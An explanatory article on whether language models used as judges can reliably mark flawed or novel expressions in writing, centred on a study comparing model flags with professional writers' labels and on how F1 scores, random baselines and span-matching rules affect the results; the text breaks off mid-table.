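# Can language models reliably point out bad writing?

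## What does it mean for a language model to find a problem in a text?

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text and produce new text on request. People also use them to evaluate writing, for instance to grade essays or comment on drafts, and researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. Whether an LLM judge can point out bad writing depends first on the form of its answer.

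### Scores, choices and marked spans

A judge can score a whole text, say 4 out of 5 for clarity, or choose the better of two texts. It can also mark stretches of a text, which researchers call spans, and give a reason for each mark.

Scores and choices are the more common forms. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) calls them pointwise and pairwise evaluation, and adds a listwise variant in which the judge ranks several texts at once. Scores suit tasks where the absolute level matters. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how models grade mathematics, gives rubric-based grading and educational feedback as examples. Choices tend to agree better with human opinion, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), because the judge can compare each text with the other. But the order of the two texts can change the verdict, and length and tone affect choices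 more than they do scores. The two forms can also contradict each other. For example, a judge may give text A a 5 and text B a 4, then prefer B when comparing them directly.

A score does not show a writer which part of a text to fix, and a choice between two texts shows only that one was preferred. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) make this complaint about human ratings in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) describe the same problem in training a model on feedback. In *From annotation to reasoning*, they point out that a preference for one whole essay over another gives a model little information about whether the evidence or the inference went wrong.

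Marked spans show the writer where to look. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines a mark as a start point, an end point, a category and, optionally, a reason. As Hershcovich and colleagues note, a model's written explanation can differ from the computation that produced its answer, so the writer still needs to check a sensible-sounding reason against the text.

Marking spans is also the hardest of the three tasks. A judge that chooses between two texts will be right about half the time by guessing. To mark spans in a 400-word passage, the judge has to pick the few that matter from 80,200 unbroken stretches of one or more words, or decide that there are none.

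There is a mechanical difficulty as well. A language model of this type produces text, and it has no built-in way of pointing at the text it has just read. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, describe three workarounds:

- The model copies out the whole text and puts tags around the spans. Models often "fix" the text as they copy, correcting typos or changing capitals.
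- The model gives the position of each span as a number. Models count unreliably, so the numbers are partly guesses.
- The model quotes the words of each span. The quotation may not match the original, and if the same words occur twice, nobody can tell which occurrence the model meant.

The copying problem matters especially when a model critiques writing, because the error it silently corrects while quoting may be the one the writer needed to hear about. Semin and colleagues devised a method that restricts the model, while it is quoting, to unbroken runs of words from the input. This guarantees that the quotation is accurate, but the model can still quote words that don't contain the problem.

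### Kinds of writing problem

Writing problems differ in how much a reader has to look at, or know, in order to see them.

A reader can spot a grammatical error from the sentence alone. Kasner and colleagues illustrate their method with a translation from German, "The quick brown fox jump over the lazy fox". Anyone who knows English can see that "jump" should be "jumps". The second "fox" is also wrong, but finding that error requires the German original, which has a dog there.

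A non-sensical expression makes no sense in any context. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had professional writers read short passages of fiction closely, and gave them the example "from it cloud on East Tenth Street". The phrase "from their apartment on East Tenth Street" would be fine.

A non-pragmatic expression is illogical, awkward or odd in its context, even if it makes sense alone. Suppose a passage says that Alice's life had become sad and dull, and then continues "And so Alice flourished". That sentence is fine by itself, but here "And so" presents Alice's flourishing as a result of the sadness. A judge can catch this only if it checks whether the sentence follows from the earlier one. Other cases involve no contradiction. The same instructions include "her fingers tended to his fire" as an example of a phrase that may simply sound unnatural, and two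 competent readers could more easily disagree about that. In this scheme, an expression that makes no sense in any context also counts as non-pragmatic, so this category is the wider of the two.

A confusing passage may contain no error. In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson gave people a paragraph that included the instruction "First, you arrange things into different groups depending on their makeup". The paragraph was about washing clothes, which almost everyone knows how to do, but it never said so. The Reading Hall of Fame's *The Adventures of John Bransford in Memoriam* describes such paragraphs as quite challenging until readers received a cue to what they already knew. One group learned the topic only after reading. The researchers concluded, in a passage quoted by the teaching site InThinking, that knowing about a subject does not help unless the reader has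 that knowledge in mind at the time.

Dou and colleagues allowed for this difficulty in their scheme for marking problems in news text. They separated errors, such as a sentence that contradicts itself, from reader issues, where a reader needs help from outside the text, as with "photovoltaic" in a report about a power plant. Their annotators marked reader issues more often in articles written by people than in the output of the language models of the time. Whether "photovoltaic" is a problem depends on who is reading, so a judge with no information about the audience can only guess.

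### Close reading

Close reading means carefully examining individual expressions in a passage to see what each contributes. British critics including I. A. Richards developed the method in the 1920s, the American New Critics spread it through universities over the next two decades, and literature courses still teach it. A close reader stops at a phrase, asks why the writer chose it, what else it could mean and how it fits the lines around it, and then has to defend an interpretation with evidence from the text. This slow work suits non-pragmatic expressions well, because a quick reader can read "And so Alice flourished" without noticing anything.

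It also guards against treating every oddity as a fault. Surreal and comic writers break pragmatic norms on purpose, and Saakyan and colleagues allow for this in their definition. Their instructions include "as if the tables have become heavier since she walked in" as an example of a phrase that a reader might find surprising in a good way. The phrase is illogical, but what matters is whether its strangeness improves the passage, and a rule that flags illogical statements cannot determine that.

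Careful readers can also reach different conclusions. Hershcovich and colleagues discuss a story by Karen Blixen in which the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader could take this as a hint that the woman will soon die and another as gentle comedy, and the text gives some support to both readings. Hershcovich and colleagues propose asking separately whether a reading contains plain errors, how well the evidence supports it and how plausible experts find it. An objection to a phrase could be checked in the same three ways.

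In *KRISTEVA*, Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested language models on close reading. They collected 49 student essays from an introductory literature course, dropped those with low grades, and used models to convert the rest into 1,331 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover eleven tasks, from naming a stylistic feature to explaining how it connects with the historical background. Nineteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, where guessing would give about 25%. The best human score beat the best model on ten of the eleven tasks. This lead is at most suggestive, because there were only three human readers, each answered only a sample of the questions, and on some tasks one of them scored zero while another did well. Their weighted average across all tasks was also lower than the best model's, at 65.6%.

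The best model was right 98.6% of the time on questions about where in a passage a feature appears, but it chose from a short list of answers. A judge that marks spans has to come up with the candidate spans itself, so these scores are limited evidence of how well a model can criticize a text.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) instead used 236 open questions and tested much newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one question, a speaker has promised a friend a lot of backstory, and the friend replies "Drop the lore man". The reply could mean "tell me" or "leave it out", and a model must give both readings to get full marks. Another question asks how a speech shows Othello's jealous suspicions, although Othello has none at that point in the play. Models did best on logical relations between statements and on some questions about discourse.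 Even the strongest had trouble with ambiguity, literary style, reference and misleading assumptions.

### Counting hits and misses

Researchers check a judge that marks spans by comparing its marks with those of human readers. For example, a passage might have 50 candidates, meaning expressions that the judge could flag. Human readers consider 4 of them flawed. The judge flags 6, including 2 of those 4.

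| | Readers: flawed | Readers: not flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 2 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) | 6 |
| Judge did not flag it | 2 (false negatives) | 42 (true negatives) | 44 |
| Total | 4 | 46 | 50 |

"True" and "false" here mean agreement and disagreement with the human labels, and the labels may themselves be wrong. The usual measures all come from this table:

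- Precision is the share of the judge's flags that match the human labels: 2 out of 6, or 33%. A writer who follows up every flag will find that two thirds of them lead nowhere.
- Recall is the share of the flawed expressions that the judge found: 2 out of 4, or 50%. Sensitivity, a term more common in medical testing, is the same quantity.
- F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here that gives 0.40, or 40 on a scale of 0 to 100.
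- Specificity is the share of the sound expressions that the judge left alone: 42 out of 46, or 91%.
- The base rate is the share of candidates that are flawed in the first place: 4 out of 50, or 8%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A judge that flagged all 50 expressions would have 100% recall and 8% precision. The ordinary average would be 54%, while F1 would be about 15%.

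F1 ignores the 42 true negatives. This matters most for a passage with nothing wrong in it, because a judge that correctly marks nothing gets no credit under F1. Kasner and colleagues added a separate score for texts in which the judge, the human or both marked nothing. The score is 1 if neither marked anything, and if only one of them did, it falls with each mark.

The judge's flag may also match a reader's mark only in part. If a reader marks only "flourished" and the judge flags "And so Alice flourished", it is not obvious whether to count the flag as a hit. Kasner and colleagues give partial credit by counting characters. The flag would earn 10/23 towards precision, because 10 of its 23 characters overlap with the reader's mark, and full credit towards recall. Other studies count any sufficiently similar pair as a complete match, so F1 scores from different studies are not always comparable.

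### Agreement with people varies by task

There is broad evidence on how often LLM judges agree with people about scores and category labels. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection they built from 20 datasets of human judgements. They gave the models the same instructions as the human judges, where these existed. For category labels, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o, one of the stronger models of the time, reached 0.84 on one set of instruction-following judgements and 0.01 on medical safety. No model was best at everything, and all of them had low agreement with people on how engaging a text was.

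On graded ratings, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, though they call this speculative. They advise checking a model against human labels for the particular task before using it as a judge.

The models in that study are now old, but results still depend on the task. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five models and three people rate the same answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met requirements that a rater could verify, the models agreed with people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other. This fell to 66% for invented content and 58% for whether the language was acceptable.

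## What happened when models were asked to read like professional writers?

The most direct test is a study that Saakyan and colleagues posted in September 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Twenty-six professional writers labelled expressions in short passages of fiction, and language models then tried to find the same expressions. The models were much better at finding the expressions the writers thought novel than the ones they thought awkward or illogical.

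### The passages

Saakyan and colleagues began by asking a different question, whether n-gram novelty is a good measure of creativity. An n-gram is a run of n words, and a text has high n-gram novelty if many of its runs do not occur in a model's training data. A string of random words would score very high, so they called an expression creative only if it was novel, made sense by itself and fitted its context. The labels for bad writing are partly a by-product of this definition.

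The researchers took 50 passages of about 400 words each from *The New Yorker* and had two open models, OLMo and the larger, newer OLMo-2, write a counterpart to each passage. Each prompt contained a one-sentence summary of the original and a request for a story fragment of the same length in the style of the same author. The researchers discarded attempts that ignored the request, including one that OLMo wrote entirely in Spanish. They used these models because the training data is public, so anyone can check whether a sequence of words appears in it. They also searched the data for long sequences from the *New Yorker* passages to make sure the models had not seen those passages in training.

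In a small follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 used the same summaries to write counterparts to five of the passages. Altogether, the writers made 8,618 annotations of 2,783 expressions.

### What the writers labelled

Each writer saw a passage in which a program had already highlighted some expressions, about half of the total, using a low threshold for n-gram novelty. For each highlighted expression, the writer answered whether it made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context and flowed naturally, and whether it was novel. Writers could also highlight creative expressions that the program had not, but they were instructed not to highlight "bad" ones.

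Writers had to explain why they called an expression novel. In one passage, a fallen pine bough lay across a roof "like the severed hand of a giant", which a writer called "delightfully fresh and original". A writer found "the days of the week whisk by like panties" surprising, funny and central to the passage's idea. The plain sentence "You're the ugliest woman I've ever seen" also counted as novel, because the passage had until then been a harmless account of a date. Judging novelty can therefore require as much attention to context as judging awkwardness.

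Writers were not asked to explain why an expression failed to fit. The two examples from the instructions, "And so Alice flourished" and "her fingers tended to his fire", have very different problems but would get the same label. And if a model flags the right expression for a silly reason, there is no human explanation to compare it with.

N-gram novelty was a poor guide to what the writers found creative. About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty did not strike them as creative. In their slides, Saakyan and colleagues add that about a quarter of the distinct creative expressions had less unusual wording than the average expression.

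OLMo-2's awkward expressions tended to be its more unusual ones. For each standard deviation of extra unusualness, the odds that the writers thought an expression fitted fell by nearly 40%, whereas in the *New Yorker* passages unusualness had practically no effect. At an average level of unusualness, the writers were more likely to accept an expression by OLMo-2 than one from *The New Yorker*. The older OLMo did much worse than both, with odds less than a quarter of those for *The New Yorker*.

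GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 rarely wrote anything that the writers found out of place. The follow-up has only 43 non-pragmatic expressions for GPT-5 and 12 for Claude, too few to tell whether unusual wording leads to the same problem in their writing. But the odds that an expression was creative were about half as high for these two models as for the published authors.

### The task for the models

Saakyan and colleagues then gave the passages to models as LLM judges. The test had four steps:

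1. The model received a passage and one of two prompts, both based closely on the writers' instructions. One asked for every expression that is "unusual, surprising, or original given the context of the text". The other asked for every expression that does not make sense in context, has a logical or continuity problem, or sounds awkward, odd or incoherent. This second prompt included the examples about Alice and the fire. Both prompts told the model to find as many expressions as it could, but to leave out any that did not truly qualify.
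2. The model returned a list of quotations from the passage, with a justification for each. The justifications had no effect on the score.
3. A program compared the quotations with the expressions that the three writers assigned to the passage had labelled. A quotation matched a labelled expression if one contained the other, or if the two were at least 90% similar letter by letter.
4. Each quotation with a match counted as a true positive and each quotation without one as a false positive. Each labelled expression that no quotation matched counted as a false negative. F1 follows from these three numbers.

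The models' task differed slightly from the writers'. A writer answered yes or no about a highlighted expression, while the model had to find the expression in text without highlighting.

The matching rule accepts some imprecise quotes and rejects others that are nearly right. Suppose a writer has rejected "And so Alice flourished". A model gets a match whether it quotes only "flourished" or the whole paragraph. But if the passage goes on "in the city" and the model quotes "so Alice flourished in the city", neither expression contains the other, and their similarity of about 70% is too low for a match. The model gets a false positive and a false negative for what most people would call the right answer.

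Any quotation that contains the whole of a labelled expression counts as a match, however much else it includes, so a model can score well and still be vague about where the problem lies. A model that returned the entire passage as a single quotation would match every label and score a perfect 100, though the prompts ask for expressions, so a model that follows them would not do this. Quotations that are too long or too short still match, so small disagreements about where an expression starts and ends are unlikely to be the main cause of a low score.

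### The scores

GPT-5, with some worked examples in its prompt, had an F1 of 41.3 for novel expressions and 13.5 for non-pragmatic ones.

If the writers labelled five expressions in a passage as non-pragmatic and the judge returned ten quotations, one of which matched, precision would be 10%, recall 20% and F1 about 13, which is close to GPT-5's result. A comparable case for novel expressions would be twelve labels and twelve quotations, with five matches. These are only illustrations, because many combinations of precision and recall give the same F1. A score of 13.5 could also come from a judge that finds 43% of the labelled problems but is right in only 8% of its flags. A writer would find that judge very different from the one in the first example, because it catches more of the problems but also raises many more false alarms.

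Other frontier models had much the same results. The researchers first tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the revised study covers five models, the newest being Gemini 3 Pro. All of them scored above 40 for novel expressions and below 20 for non-pragmatic ones. Because the models come from competing companies, their similar scores probably have a shared cause, such as the way companies train them or the test itself. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to high, so too little time to think is not an obvious cause, at least for that model.

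Saakyan and colleagues conclude that people should be cautious about using LLM judges to identify problems in writing. They also call the judges' performance "quite impressive", because picking expressions at random would give a precision below 1%.

The researchers tried two ways of improving the scores. The first was few-shot prompting, in which the prompt included about 15 labelled expressions. These came from three set-aside passages, picked at random from those with a typical number of labels. The examples made little difference. If the models had misunderstood what kind of expression to look for, 15 examples should have cleared up some of the confusion. But 15 may have been too few to convey what 26 different writers find awkward.

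The second method was fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained four models on 60% of the labelled data and tested them on the rest. Three were small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo-2, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. All four did worse than the large reasoning models.

This result compares small or older models that had the extra training with newer, stronger ones that did not. It shows that a modest amount of training on this data could not make up for the difference in general ability, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not have this training, so we don't know how they would do with it. The writers also rejected relatively few expressions, so the trained models had few examples of bad writing to learn from.

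### A model that scores whole passages

Scoring passages with a reward model gave a more promising but less certain result. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models, which score a passage's quality from 1 to 10, on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs paired with versions that expert writers had edited. Saakyan and colleagues used this kind of model to score their own passages and compared the scores with the writers' labels.

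Each extra point from the reward model went with 27% higher odds that an expression in the passage was creative and, in a second analysis, 32% higher odds that an expression fitted its context. But when a version of the second analysis in the paper's appendix also accounts for who produced the passage (a human author, OLMo or OLMo-2), the increase drops to about 13%, with an uncertainty range that includes no effect. The reward model may have mostly recognized the weaker source, and been much less able to tell which passages by the same source had more problems. The 27% figure doesn't account for the source either, so it may have the same weakness.

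### Do the flags predict which text readers prefer?

A model that misjudges most individual expressions could still be useful for comparing texts, as long as it flags more expressions in the worse text. Saakyan and colleagues tested this with two collections of human preferences between pairs of texts. GPT-5, given worked examples, listed the novel and the non-pragmatic expressions in both texts of each pair. The researchers divided the counts by text length, took the difference within each pair, and checked whether it predicted which text a reader had chosen.

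In one collection, Style Mimic, expert writers compare short literary passages written in the style of 50 well-known authors. The other comes from LM Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two AI models. The test used 450 judgements from each.

| Readers | What GPT-5 counted | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Novel expressions | 1.88 | 1.14 to 3.10 | 0.014 |
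| Experts | Non-pragmatic expressions | 0.95 | 0.59 to 1.51 | 0.83 |
| Crowd | Novel expressions | 1.24 | 1.00 to 1.55 | 0.054 |
| Crowd | Non-pragmatic expressions | 0.77 | 0.61 to 0.96 | 0.020 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers tended to choose the text with more of these expressions, and a ratio below 1 means that they tended to avoid it. Each ratio is for a difference of one unit on the researchers' rescaled measure. If two passages would otherwise be equally likely to be chosen, a ratio of 1.88 gives the one with more novel expressions about a 65% chance, and a ratio of 0.77 gives the one with more non-pragmatic expressions about a 43% chance.

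The number of expressions GPT-5 listed as novel was related to the experts' preferences, but the number it listed as non-pragmatic was not. This fits the F1 scores. Together, the two counts accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the experts' choices. Most of what the statistical model could explain depended on which authors and which expert were involved. The counts accounted for about 2% of the variation in the crowd's choices.

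GPT-5's result for novelty is also less impressive because a simpler method did almost as well. The Creativity Index, which measures how far a text can be pieced together from existing text on the web, predicted the experts' choices with an odds ratio of 1.66. GPT-5's novelty ratings do align with expert preferences more than the index does, as the abstract says, but the difference is small. When the researchers put both measures into one analysis, neither had a clear effect of its own. It is therefore hard to say how much of GPT-5's success came from reading the passages closely and how much from noticing unusual wording.

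The contrast between experts and the crowd is harder to interpret. Saakyan and colleagues say in their slides that GPT-5's judgements about non-pragmatic expressions "only align with crowd preferences", and they suggest in the paper that experts and the crowd may disagree about such expressions. They could be right, as experts may, for instance, forgive an odd phrase in an ambitious passage when a casual reader would not.

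The published figures do not establish that the effect differs between the experts and the crowd. The interval for the experts runs from 0.59 to 1.51, and the crowd's result of 0.77 is well inside it. The effect on experts could be as large as the effect on the crowd, or larger, and a sample of this size might still have missed it. To show a difference, the researchers would need to compare the two effects directly, and on these figures the gap between them is smaller than its margin of error.

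The groups also read different texts. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who had used both collections before, Style Mimic passages have 200 to 400 words, while LM Arena texts have up to 2,500. The LM Arena texts are all by AI models, while Style Mimic includes work by trained writers. Perhaps the texts the crowd judged had more obvious mistakes, which GPT-5 could find and anyone would dislike. Testing whether expertise matters would require experts and non-experts to judge the same pairs.

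It is also unclear what the experts were comparing. Saakyan and colleagues describe each Style Mimic pair as two imitations of a famous author, one by a writer with a creative writing degree and one by a language model. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe each pair as an excerpt from an award-winning author and an imitation by another person. The collection may include both kinds of pair. Almost any polished passage by a professional has few real blunders, so if both passages in a pair are of that quality, even a perfect count of non-pragmatic expressions would do little to predict which one an expert prefers.

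At least two explanations remain for the missing effect. GPT-5 may have flagged the wrong expressions, as its F1 score suggests, or the experts may have based their choices on other things, such as voice or insight. Having the experts mark the non-pragmatic expressions in the Style Mimic passages could help separate these explanations. If the experts' marks predicted their choices and GPT-5's did not, GPT-5's flagging errors would explain the missing effect.

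The crowd result suggests that GPT-5's count can help predict which of two AI-written texts people will like less. That might be useful to a developer who has to rank thousands of texts. But it doesn't mean that a particular flag is right, and a writer revising a draft has to deal with the flags one at a time.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this test with a model from 2026. The newest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025, so the scores all come from models at least a year old. Current models may do better.

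In the closest recent work, from October 2026, Foster and colleagues tested newer models by asking them questions about literature and language. Most of the related tests they review are similar. PersLitEval has multiple-choice questions about Persian literature, and VIVID has models classify and explain Vietnamese idioms and proverbs. PaCE is somewhat closer to the problem of non-pragmatic expressions, since a model has to distinguish contexts that support an inference from those that do not. A model could do well on all of these tests and still miss an awkward phrase that no question pointed to.

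The test should be fairly easy to rerun. Saakyan and colleagues have published the code for testing the judges, and researchers can request access to the writers' labels, which are in a password-protected file. The password makes the labels less likely to have ended up in the training data of newer models, so an improved score would be easier to trust.

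## How good is a low score when almost any phrase could be flagged?

GPT-5 had an F1 score of 41.3 for novel expressions and 13.5 for non-pragmatic ones. A model equally good at finding both could still get two very different scores, because F1 also depends on how many expressions there are to find, how long they are and what counts as a match.

### The same skill can give different scores

Suppose a passage has 50 candidates, and a judge finds 70% of the expressions it is looking for (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of the others (a specificity of 90%). Suppose also that 2 of the candidates are flawed and 5 are especially good. Over many passages like this one, the judge would average the following results:

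| | Looking for 2 flawed phrases | Looking for 5 good phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| False flags | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Precision | 23% | 44% |
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| F1 | 34 | 54 |

The number of false flags hardly changes, because nearly all the candidates are wrong answers in both cases. But when the judge looks for flaws, there are fewer correct flags, so a larger share of the flags are false. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem. A fairly accurate test can give mostly false alarms, because so few of the people tested are ill.

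To make up for this, a judge has to wrongly flag a much smaller share of the candidates. If it still finds 70% of the phrases it is looking for, and we want half of its flags to be correct, it can wrongly flag about 8% of the other candidates when there are 5 good phrases to find, but only about 3% when there are 2 flawed ones.

Fifty candidates is realistic for the close-reading study, where a program highlighted about 25 expressions per passage, roughly half of the total. But the models worked without the highlighting and could quote any of the 80,200 stretches of words in a 400-word passage. Specificity means little with so many candidates. A judge that returned ten quotations, nine of them wrong, would have a specificity above 99.9%, and a judge with a specificity of 90% would return about 8,000 quotations. F1 avoids this by ignoring true negatives, but it still varies with the base rate.

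### Two ways of comparing a score with chance

One way to allow for a task's difficulty is to estimate what a judge would score by guessing. In the first version of their study, Saakyan and colleagues estimated that random choice would give a precision below 1%. In the revised version, they simulated random choice. For each passage, a program drew the number of picks and the length of each from distributions fitted to the writers' labels, so the picks resembled the labels in number and length but could fall anywhere in the text.

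These random picks had an F1 of 9.6 for novel expressions and 2.3 for non-pragmatic ones. Precision is close to F1 when there are about as many picks as labels, so their precision would be around 10% and 2%, both higher than the original estimate. The simulation is the fairer comparison because it counts lucky matches.

| | Novel | Non-pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's F1 | 41.3 | 13.5 |
| F1 of random picks | 9.6 | 2.3 |
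| GPT-5's score as a multiple of chance | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Share of the distance from chance to 100 | 35% | 11% |

GPT-5 therefore does better on flaws by one comparison and worse by the other.

The multiple measures how much better the model does than guessing. It is the more useful figure for a researcher who wants to know whether the model has picked up any signal, or for an editor who would otherwise spot-check phrases at random. However, the highest possible multiple falls as the score for guessing rises, from about 43 when guessing scores 2.3 to about 10 when it scores 9.6.

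The share of the distance is the judge's score minus the random score, divided by 100 minus the random score. Cohen's kappa has the same form. This figure is useful to a writer who wants to know how closely the model reproduces a set of careful readings. Treating 100 as attainable overstates how consistent the labels are, because the writers did not always agree with each other.

Neither figure shows whether GPT-5 is less skilled at finding flaws than at finding good phrases. The judge in the 50-candidate example has the same sensitivity and specificity for both tasks. Picking as many phrases at random as there are labels would score 4 on flaws and 10 on good phrases. The judge does 8.5 times better than chance on flaws and 5.4 times better on good phrases, but covers only 31% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on flaws, compared with 49% on good phrases. GPT-5's results have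 the same pattern, which in the judge's case comes entirely from the base rate.

The multiple is also much less certain than it looks, because the 95% interval for the random score on non-pragmatic expressions runs from 0.0 to 4.9. At 4.9, GPT-5's score would be only 2.8 times the random score, and as the random score approaches zero, the multiple grows without limit. So we can't be confident that GPT-5 beats chance by a larger multiple on flaws than on novelty. The share is steadier, staying between 9% and 14% across the same interval, compared with 32% to 38% for novel expressions.

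GPT-5's two shares are further apart than those in the example, so it may still be worse at finding flaws than novel expressions. To estimate roughly how much worse, suppose that the random scores are the base rates, 9.6% and 2.3%, and that GPT-5 returned about as many novel expressions as the writers had labelled. Its F1 of 41.3 would then mean a sensitivity of about 41% and a specificity of about 94%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would score about 20 on flaws. It actually scored 13.5, so the lower base rate would explain roughly three quarters of the gap between its two scores.

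That fraction depends heavily on the uncertain 2.3. If the true figure were 4.9, equal skill would give a score of about 31 on flaws, leaving most of the gap unexplained. If it were 1.3, equal skill would explain the whole gap. A random score is also not quite a base rate, because it depends on the length of the picks and the matching rule as well as the number of labels.

### Why the two random scores differ

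The two random scores differ by a factor of four, which is odd because the numbers of labels are similar. The writers labelled 722 distinct expressions as novel (between six and seven per passage) and 589 as non-pragmatic (between five and six). If only the number of labels mattered, the random scores would differ by a factor of about 1.2. The difference in label numbers also does little to explain GPT-5's results. The judge from the 50-candidate example would score about 59 with the study's average number of novel labels and about 55 with its average number of non-pragmatic ones.

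Some of the difference between the random scores may be luck. If the researchers drew their random picks from the 40% of passages they used to test the fine-tuned models, a score of 2.3 would come from only about five matches. Random picks probably do score higher on novel expressions than on non-pragmatic ones, because the interval for novel expressions starts at 5.3 and the other ends at 4.9, but the true ratio could be well below four.

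An uneven spread of labels is an unlikely explanation. The older OLMo model wrote many more awkward expressions than the other sources, so non-pragmatic labels probably cluster in its passages. But the program drew the number of picks for each passage without regard to how many labels the passage had, so clustering should have little effect on the total number of lucky matches.

The lengths of the labels may matter more. Under the study's main matching rule, a quotation matches a label if one contains the other. The number of positions where a random pick matches a label is therefore the difference in their lengths plus one. A seven-word pick matches a seven-word label in only one position, but it matches a seventeen-word label in eleven. This makes labels of varied lengths easier to match by accident.

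This effect can be large enough to account for the difference. Take a 400-word passage with six labels, each seven words long. A random seven-word pick has about a 1.5% chance of matching one of them. Now suppose that three of the labels have two words and three have twelve, and that the random picks have the same mix of lengths. The average length is still seven words, but the chance of a match rises to about 9%. (The study also accepts spans that are at least 90% similar, which adds little here.)

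Novel labels may vary more in length than non-pragmatic ones. All the non-pragmatic labels were expressions that the program had highlighted, and it had divided the text mainly at punctuation marks. For novelty, the writers could also select expressions they found creative, of any length, including parts of the highlighted ones. They added more than 200. Saakyan and colleagues do not say in their description of the task whether the scoring included these additions. Anyone with access to the labels could test this explanation by measuring the lengths in both sets and repeating the random draw with and without the writers' additions.

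If it is right, the same lenient scoring would have helped GPT-5 on novel expressions and would account for some of its lead there.

The way the labels were collected also lowers scores for finding flaws. The researchers told the writers not to select "bad" expressions of their own, so about half of each passage could not contain a non-pragmatic label. A model that correctly flags an awkward phrase in that half gets a false positive. If flaws were equally common in both halves, a judge that flagged every flaw and nothing else would have a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67. The real penalty is probably smaller, because the program had highlighted the more unusual wording and the rest may have fewer flaws.

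### How matching rules treat long and short flags

Two readers who object to the same thing often mark it differently. *MisSpans* (2026), a study of false claims in news, gives the example "Vaccines cause serious long term side effects in children". One reader marks "cause serious long term" and the other marks "long term side effects". A relaxed rule counts this as agreement. A stricter rule splits the marked words into three parts, and the readers agree only on "long term". The two marks would not match under the rule in the close-reading study, because neither contains the other and they are not similar enough.

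Flags that are much too long match more easily under that rule. In a 400-word passage, a random five-word quotation has about a 0.3% chance of matching a particular five-word label. The chance is about 4% for a 20-word quotation and 13% for a 50-word one.

The random baseline does not correct for this, because its picks are as long as the writers' labels. A model that usually quotes whole sentences would match more labels by chance than the baseline does. A fairer baseline would use random picks with the same number and lengths as the model's quotations.

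Other studies use different matching rules. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which has models quote evidence from a text, also accepts two spans as a match if either contains the other, or if they share at least 60% of their combined words. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how to detect invented content, proposes counting a flag as correct only if it lies entirely inside a labelled span, and a labelled span as found if it contains at least one flag. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether models can find cultural errors, accepts a match if the number of words two spans share, divided by the number they cover together, exceeds a cutoff.

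The table below applies these rules to the label "And so Alice flourished". The paragraph in the last column has 60 words and 330 characters, including the labelled phrase.

| Rule | Used in | Flag: "flourished" | Flag: "so Alice flourished in the city" | Flag: the whole paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contains the other, or 90% similar | Saakyan and colleagues | Match | No match | Match |
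| One contains the other, or 60% word overlap | *STaR-DRO* | Match | No match | Match |
| Flag lies inside the label | *Mycelium* | Match | No match | No match |
| More than 20% word overlap | *JuICE* | Match | Match | No match |
| Partial credit by character | Kasner and colleagues | F1 of 61 | F1 of 70 | F1 of 13 |

The 20% cutoff gives the most sensible results in this example, and there is some evidence that it works more generally. *JuICE* used a language model to decide whether pairs of flags, read with their explanations, referred to the same problem. Of the cutoffs tested, 20% reproduced these decisions best, with an average F1 of 0.79. The comparison relies on another model's judgement, but it suggests that two flags with only a modest overlap usually concern the same problem.

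Character-level scoring penalizes long flags because every unnecessary character lowers precision. The paragraph in the table has full recall but only 7% precision. Longer flags can still raise a character-level score if the original flags were too short. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system for finding errors in translations involving Arabic dialects. Widening the system's flags raised its score by 0.9 points out of 100 under a measure based partly on character overlap. The gain was only 0.2 points under a rule that matched whole spans and gave partial credit, because the extra characters covered more of the errors but made each match between a flag and an error less precise.

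A low character-level score also doesn't mean that the flags are wrong. Kasner and colleagues checked a sample of model flags by hand, and the flags they judged correct had only 51% character overlap with human marks, even when the comparison ignored the type of error.

### Too many flags or too few

F1 also doesn't show whether a judge flags too much or too little. If the readers labelled five flaws in a passage, a judge that makes one flag, which is correct, has an F1 of 33, and so does a judge that makes 19 flags, four of them correct.

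This happens with real models. Kasner and colleagues asked several models, all of them now old, to mark errors in 2,854 translations that professional translators had already marked:

| | Flags | Translations with no flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 2,090 | 66% | | | |
| Llama 3.3 | 6,361 | 6% | 12% | 23% | 15.5 |
| o3-mini | 3,039 | 36% | 17% | 16% | 16.0 |

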